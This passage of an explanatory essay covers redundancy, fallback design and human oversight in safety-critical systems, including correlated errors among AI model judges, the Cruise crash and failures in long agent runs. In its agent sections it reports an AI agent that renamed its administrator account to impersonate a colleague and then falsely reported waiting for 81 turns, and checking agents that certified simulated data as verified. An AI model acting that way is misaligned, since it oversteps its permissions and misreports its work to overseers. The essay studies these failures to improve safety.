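| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
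| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Programs from the two universities shared faults, so a common education does not easily explain this. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults affected two or more programs.

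Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. They advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but they did not say that it never works. Some of the method's proponents still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson repeated in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

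Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If every input were equally hard, θ would always be the same and the multiplication would hold. When θ varies, the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

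(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The variance can't be negative, so the result is never lower than the independent figure. Suppose that programs fail only on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and on each of those with probability 0.01. A single program then fails with probability 0.0001, like the pump. But two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.000001, which is a hundred times the independent figure, even though the programmers worked independently.

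Littlewood and Miller later extended the analysis to programs written by different methods. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the programs can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. The number of versions therefore matters less than whether they tend to fail on different inputs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with AI programs that write software. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle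 that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68 per cent of the trios never failed. Part of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none failed more than 419 times. This suggests that most of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which voting cannot remove.

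### Cameras, radar and lidar

A driverless car can use sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera records light, lidar times the return of laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Downer calls this functional diversity. The redundant parts work from different inputs, so conditions that defeat one may spare another. Darkness blinds a camera but not lidar or radar. Fog can hamper both the camera and the lidar because both use light. Radar passes through fog but gives a coarser picture.

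Downer notes that a single cause, such as strong buffeting or moisture, can damage instruments that measure quite different things. In a car, one program also usually has to interpret the data from all the sensors. A second radar would not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because the first detected her and the software then misjudged her path.

The safety gained from redundancy also depends on how the sensors' reports are combined. Suppose that each of three independent sensors misses 1 per cent of obstacles and reports an obstacle on 1 per cent of clear roads. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes on about 3 per cent of clear roads. If it brakes only when all three report one, it misses about 3 per cent of obstacles but brakes on one clear road in a million. If it brakes when at least two report one, both error rates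 are about 0.03 per cent. Redundancy against missed obstacles can therefore increase false alarms, which worried Uber when it introduced its braking delay.

Disagreement between redundant components is most useful when the system can respond to it safely. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two separately written programs ran side by side. If their results differed, the signals turned red, so nobody had to know which program was right.

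### AI models that check one another

Developers often use one AI model to check another's output and treat agreement as a sign that the output is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write down how often this must fail. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

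*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The correlation ρ between two components' failures is closely related to the beta factor. If two pumps each fail with probability *p* = 0.0001 and ρ is 0.05, the probability that both fail is about 0.000005, the same as with a beta factor of 0.05. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, both will accept 4 per cent of them if their errors are independent and 8.8 per cent if ρ is 0.3.

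Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge tended to overrate weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

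Larger panels do not add much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. By a standard formula, *k* votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, but people also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

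In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of June 2026, on competition mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, so no rule for voting or selecting among their answers could have produced a right answer to those problems. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, and it shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail at once.

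Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in checking a model with one from another developer. They tested 15 models on claims known to be true or false, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. For another type, joint acceptance rose slightly even though the correlation fell. This can happen because, in the formula, joint acceptance also depends on the models' error rates. For the two models with 20 per cent error rates, lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts joint acceptance from 8.8 to 7.2 per cent, while lowering both error rates to 15 per cent with ρ still at 0.3 cuts it to 6.1 per cent.

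Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, one of those answers must be wrong, and two models that both do this share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is correct, but much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent overall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on a small set of science questions, but its warning that agreement across developers is not itself evidence of correctness goes a little far. A check that works differently, such as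 running a piece of code instead of asking a second model to read it, is more likely to catch what both models miss.

### When the backups are people

Pumps do not know that they have a spare. People do, and they may behave differently because of it. The political scientist Scott Sagan takes this up in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was rushing to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

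- *Common-mode error.* A single fault can defeat all the guards together. Each new recruit might be a terrorist's accomplice, and one insider may be enough to defeat the rest.
- *Social shirking.* Each guard relaxes in the belief that another will act.
- *Overcompensation.* Managers who feel safer take on more danger, for instance by running more hazardous facilities.

Downer sees something like overcompensation in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings in the shuttle's booster rockets had problems, but it trusted a second ring behind each one to hold.

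Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan had shown what could happen but not how strong the effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also started at 75 per cent but multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table shows the force's overall effectiveness in each version, assuming the force succeeds if at least one guard does.

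| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless in one column and almost unbeatable in another, and no public data showed which was closer to the truth. Bunn finds the subtractive version less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think that effectiveness falls to zero at six guards. He adds that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Some American guards said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if there were more of them. A traitor who would be disastrous in a force of five may make little difference in a force of twenty. A larger force can also require that nobody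 perform a critical task alone. Bunn recommends measuring the effect of adding guards in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

Navid Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and reports support for two. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, and overcompensation left the system more exposed to infiltration, but neither reduced security by itself. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand the managers' capacity to control guards along with the number of guards.

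This is weak support, because the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the conference version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness drops to 70 per cent when the force is 20 per cent larger than needed, and to a minimum of 55 per cent when it is twice as large. A force 20 per cent larger than needed therefore has 1.2 × 0.7 = 84 per cent of the intended power, while a doubled force has 110 per cent. Because of the assumed minimum, hiring enough guards always makes up for shirking in the model. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but provides no evidence about real guards. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical model of teams, likewise concludes that adding members can lower reliability when each leaves the effort to others.

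### When another backup helps

An added backup makes a system safer if it prevents more accidents than it causes. With the two pumps and a β of 5 per cent, the spare prevents about 95 losses of pumping per million journeys, so it is worth having unless it is very dangerous. A third pump of the same kind would prevent at most nine losses per billion journeys. If it had even a one-in-100-million chance per journey of starting a serious fire, it would do more harm than good.

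After the first backup, money is usually better spent on reducing shared failures than on adding more backups. Separate power supplies, different maintenance crews and parts that work on different principles all lower β, and cutting it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent makes the pair of pumps about five times safer. Frequent tests of the idle pump find failures that nobody has noticed. For software and AI models, another version helps if it succeeds where the existing ones fail. Developers have to measure this on hard cases.

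Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Downer thinks aviation avoids this problem mainly because new airliners closely resemble old ones, whose safety record regulators know from long service. A new kind of machine has no such record, so its regulators must rely more on calculations that assume independence.

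## What should a system do when it can no longer operate safely?

When no spare part can take over, a system needs a fallback. Suppose mud covers the delivery robot's camera, and the camera and the laser scanner begin to disagree about what lies ahead. A complete fallback has five stages:

1. *Detect* the problem, here from the disagreement.
2. *Decide* whether the normal controller is still fit to steer.
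3. *Switch* to a simpler controller that uses only the scanner.
4. *Reach a safer state*, such as standing against a wall with the lights flashing.
5. *Restore service* once somebody has cleaned the lens.

A system that has switched to a backup controller also needs a rule for when to switch back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *latched* systems, which stay under the backup controller until they meet a release condition, from *unlatched* ones, which return to the normal controller as soon as they are back in a safe state. An unlatched robot with a half-clean lens might switch back and forth every few seconds, much as AWS's automatic failover kept removing working servers and putting them back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control to the normal controller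 only when the system is both safe and stable.

### Where stopping is safe

A factory press that stamps sheet metal can simply stop, which keeps it from crushing anyone and only interrupts production. An aeroplane can't stop in flight because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues give circling at a safe height as a fallback for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit as one for spacecraft. Circling is only a temporary measure, since the aircraft must land before its fuel runs out.

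A driverless car that can no longer operate safely can stop in its traffic lane, but the driver behind may not stop in time, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. Pulling over is usually better, but the car must still be able to steer and detect its surroundings well enough to reach the roadside. Cruise (2024), General Motors' driverless-taxi company, described five levels of fallback in documents it filed with a California regulator. The level depends on how much driving ability the car has left.

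| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless hidden malfunction | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
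| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Stopping in the lane comes last because it is the only manoeuvre the car can still perform after losing nearly all its other functions. The scheme assumes that the car can accurately detect how severe its failures are.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can seldom prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, is safe in every situation. The *Simplex architecture* avoids the need for such a proof by pairing the complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let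 the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete anything, and a short check then shows whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

Driving is harder because no short check can confirm that a steering command is the right one. A Simplex system checks instead whether the command leaves a way out:

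1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. A monitor predicts the state the car would be in after carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the car to safety from that state.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The monitor repeats the check many times a second and returns control when the release condition holds.

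Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, which means checking and correcting a controller's commands while the system runs. Other forms change a dangerous command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller.

The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. Sha says the 777 should stay within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

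The normal controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, whatever the reason the pilot had stopped flying.

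For the same reason, engineers can replace the complex controller without reverifying the safety mechanism. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance adds confidence but does not justify using a primary controller that nobody has reason to trust.

### How early must the system switch?

A car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying the rule. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the simple controller can always recover. Control should switch to that controller at the edge of this region.

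Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its simple controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres. Switching 25 metres from the wall would be too late, though, because the monitor and the brakes take time to act. If this takes *t* seconds, and the complex controller might be accelerating at *a* in the meantime, a car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *b* needs

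*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b*

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 6.1 metres before it brakes, reaches 20.9 metres per second, and needs another 27.3 metres to stop. The boundary should therefore be 33.4 metres from the wall. A car that switched at 25 metres would hit the wall at about 42 km/h.

| Speed | Dry road (brakes at 8 m/s²) | Wet road (brakes at 5 m/s²) |
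|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.6 m | 15.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.4 m | 49.8 m |
| 30 m/s | 68.8 m | 104.6 m |

If the delay rose to one second, as long as Uber's software held off braking in Tempe, the boundary at 20 metres per second on a dry road would move out to 54.6 metres.

The table also shows the effect of a wrong assumption about the road. A monitor set for a dry road will switch to the backup at 33.4 metres, and on a wet road the car will then hit the wall at about 46 km/h even though every part of the safety mechanism worked. Designers could always assume a wet road, but on dry days the backup would then brake 16 metres earlier than necessary, and frequent needless braking has its own dangers.

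### What runtime assurance cannot guarantee

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the simple controller and the monitor run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it keeps working despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

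Even a perfect monitor needs reliable data. If it gets the distance to the wall from the same perception program as the complex controller, and that program fails to detect the wall, the monitor will approve the command to accelerate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture from control to perception, and aims to make perception safer by using diverse algorithms or kinds of sensor.

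Some situations have no known safe state. A car already within 33.4 metres of the wall can reduce the force of the impact but cannot avoid it. A robot whose motor has failed on a railway line is unsafe where it is and cannot move away. In such cases, designers can aim to reduce the harm but cannot prove that the fallback will end safely, so it is better to prevent the system from entering these states.

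### The Cruise accident of October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk in central San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the lane of an empty driverless Cruise taxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the taxi, which then hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. The fullest technical account is a root-cause analysis that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and later made public. It measures time from the moment the taxi hit her.

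| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; the taxi is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | The taxi's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
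| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the taxi into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent doubts that the taxi could have avoided hitting her, even by reacting to the first collision. Its own calculation gives some reason to disagree, because braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi should have treated a collision a few feet away as a warning.

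The second movement had two causes. The software located collisions using its record of where objects were just before impact. The woman lay so low and close that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the taxi's side. After a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side collision it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise this and the taxi drove on.

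Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the incident, although the map was plainly wrong. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because, after a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This sensible precaution protected her only if the software also had her position right.

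A side camera captured evidence of the mistake until the end, showing the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The taxi finally stopped because of a difference in wheel speeds, a signal that did not depend on the cameras, the lidar or the map. Without that signal, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The taxi's normal driving and its fallback had a common-cause failure, meaning that the same fault made both fail. The fallback was meant to protect people when normal driving went wrong, but it chose its manoeuvre using the same object tracking that had just lost the woman. A simple controller that braked perfectly would not have helped, because the taxi had already stopped and the software needed an independent check that moving again was safe.

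Koopman concludes that a "minimal risk condition", the older name for a mitigated risk condition, is at best a relative claim. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, is beyond doubt. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi had moved off one-twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suspects that Cruise favoured quick pullovers because the public had criticised it for stranded cars that blocked traffic. That concern was legitimate, but moving too soon can maim someone, which is far worse than delaying some drivers by half a minute.

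Cruise adopted a version of this remedy when it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. The report estimates that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet has a 61 to 95 per cent chance of driving five million miles without such a collision. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles before the recall, so its safe record was weak evidence that the earlier fallback worked.

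Cruise also told its regulators too little. *Order of Suspension* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2023), issued on 24 October, took its driverless taxis off the road on the grounds that they were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop. Cruise's lawyers concluded that staff had probably tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but agreed that nobody had mentioned the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) announced a settlement in which Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for leaving the dragging out of a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Cruise had ceased operations by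 the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation.

### Fallback for software agents

An AI agent that carries out tasks by operating other programs is in a safe state when it has stopped with nothing half-done and no harm still spreading. It cannot reach that state by braking and parking, as a vehicle can, but developers have several ways to make it easier to reach.

An agent can take reversible actions first and leave any irreversible step until last. For example, it can draft an email instead of sending it, or move a file to a recycling bin instead of deleting it.

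A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state to which it can return after an error. Returning to a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has done in other systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each payment request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. But an agent's model writes the request again after a restore, and if the wording changes, a key derived from it may not match the original key. A log of completed payments that survives the restore would help, but agent software often keeps no such record.

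*Spending and rate limits* cap the damage before anyone knows something is wrong. Suppose an agent pays the same £40 invoice once a minute for eight hours overnight. It would pay out £19,200 without a limit, but a daily limit of £200 would stop it after five payments. Like the taxi's wheel-speed check, the limit works even when the agent has misjudged the situation.

Shutting down an agent needs as much planning as stopping a car. An agent moving customer records between databases may be stopped after it has deleted a record from one but before it has written it to the other. Wang and colleagues define *safe termination* as an ending that the task's specification allows, in which the agent declines to continue or hands the task over to someone else. Stock exchanges similarly plan for an orderly stop when they set rules for halting trading.

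One agent in a simulated software company needed all of these measures. It was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. Instead, it renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on waiting would have ended the run early. Restoring the agent's own state would not have restored the account's original name.

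### How errors spread through long agent runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, mostly question-answering tasks, from six multi-agent systems. For each run, a separate instance of the AI model Claude read the complete record and noted where the first harmful error entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and which safeguards could have reached it.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the original error appeared a median of 18 per cent of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67 per cent of the run later. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42 per cent of the original errors, and invented facts or results for 26 per cent.

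In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not lead to recovery either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response, typically a new plan or another attempt, in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. The new plan changed the next action but was still based on the false belief, much as Cruise's taxi changed manoeuvre while relying on the same wrong position.

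| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rules for ending a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

The last row makes checkpoints look less useful than they are, presumably because a checkpoint cannot detect an error by itself. If something else had triggered the restore, returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

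These percentages are judgements about what might have worked, as nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. No human checked the annotations as a whole, although Claude placed the error within one step of where human labellers had placed it in 59 per cent of the 88 runs. The sample contains only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake, corrected it and succeeded, so the study cannot show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. It also does not test recovery from irreversible actions, since in 92 runs no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

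A text search of all 58 runs from one of the systems showed that the AI provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Stopping with an error message would have been safe, but this fallback made a crash look like a result. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25 runs, so a developer who relied on their labels would have tried to repair the wrong part.

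## Can human supervisors catch and correct failures in time?

A person can sometimes notice a failure that no automatic check was designed to detect. At Three Mile Island, the newcomer who saw what was wrong had no procedure for that combination of faults, and AWS engineers manually restored a DNS record that their automation could not repair. Designers can write rules only for situations they have imagined. Suppose the delivery robot meets a police officer waving everyone away from a gas leak. Its software may register only a pedestrian with a moving arm, but the supervisor in the office immediately understands the gesture and can turn back every other robot in the street.

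People can also judge whether a correct output is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight, along with spotting errors and malicious manipulation. But supervisors need to be alert and well practised to do these tasks, and automation tends to leave them inattentive and out of practice.

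### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, the classic account by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants in which computers had taken over most of the control. Designers automate partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator spends most of the day watching a machine that needs no help, then has to take over when a problem occurs that the machine can't handle. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

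Staying attentive is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory findings that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was streaming television, is an extreme case of lost vigilance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another, involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the system was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road.

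Automation bias can develop even in a supervisor who keeps watching. Suppose she checks 1,000 outputs, of which ten are wrong. She objects to 80 per cent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, to 5 per cent of the right ones. That makes eight justified objections and about 50 unjustified ones, so about one in seven of her objections is justified. If engineers improve the system until only one output in 1,000 is wrong, that falls to about one in 63, even though her judgement is as good as before. She learns that her doubts are usually mistaken and stops raising them.

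Employers can reinforce the habit with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues point out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to supervising AI programs that write software, adds that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for people who intend to be careful.

Skills also fade without use. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and others. Before four Polish centres introduced an AI aid, their doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they still did without the aid. The study was observational, so some other change may have caused the drop. But Bainbridge's account would predict such a drop, and it appeared within months.

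*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that write software. If agents do all the routine work and pass only rare, difficult cases to people, those people will have lost the practice they need to handle them. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Companies that automate to save on labour have an obvious reason to resist that investment.

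### How quickly can a driver take over?

Partly automated cars let researchers measure directly whether people can step in on time. The car drives until it meets a problem, and then a driver who may have been reading has to take the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. Mean takeover times ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds and averaged about 2.7. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 550 metres in 20.

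Much of this variation has identifiable causes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that drivers responded sooner when the situation was more urgent and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration, rather than with only a visual signal or no alert. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already done one takeover in the same experiment were also faster, which suggests that experiments may underestimate takeover times on real roads, where drivers might go months without a takeover.

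A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Liang (2025) reads the analysis as showing that drivers who have more time respond more slowly but perform better. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, stress in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that they measured how long takeovers took, not their quality. They also warn that the figures are averages, so some drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

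Average takeover times are a poor basis for safety limits. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the car gives its driver 5 seconds' warning, about one driver in eleven will respond too late. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the car would have to give about 11.5 seconds' warning. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation rise together. If using a phone doubled both, the car would need to give 23 seconds' warning for the same failure rate, and very few road emergencies are apparent that early.

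### Supervisors who exist on paper

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human supervisor, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies for governments' use of algorithms. He found that they rely on people to perform oversight that most of the evidence suggests they cannot perform. The policies also create false assurance, because officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. This makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that is faulty or that it should not use at all.

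Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before the public reviewed its plan, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and then show evidence that its proposed oversight works. His argument is about decisions such as who receives a benefit or stays in jail, where an official has a recommendation and some time to think. It doesn't settle whether a trained operator with a narrow task and a reliable stop button could do better, though the demand for evidence applies equally to that kind of oversight.

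In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that after an accident, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the criticism fell on operators whose instruments had misled them. Tempe partly fits her account, since the operator broke Uber's rules but had no say in the braking delay that made her the only safeguard.

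If Green and Elish are right, having a supervisor who cannot prevent harm is worse than having none, because her presence hides the lack of a safeguard and she takes the blame when harm occurs.

### When is oversight feasible?

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They set three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention, and the delivery robot's supervisor could fail any of the five.

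| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant signs reach the overseer in time | The video is eight seconds late |
| Information detection | She notices them | Forty camera feeds share one screen |
| Information interpretation | She understands what they mean | She thinks a stranded robot is waiting for a pedestrian |
| Oversight capability | She has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Only her manager may stop the whole fleet |
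| Intervention feasibility | Some available action would still help | The robot's motor has failed on the rails |

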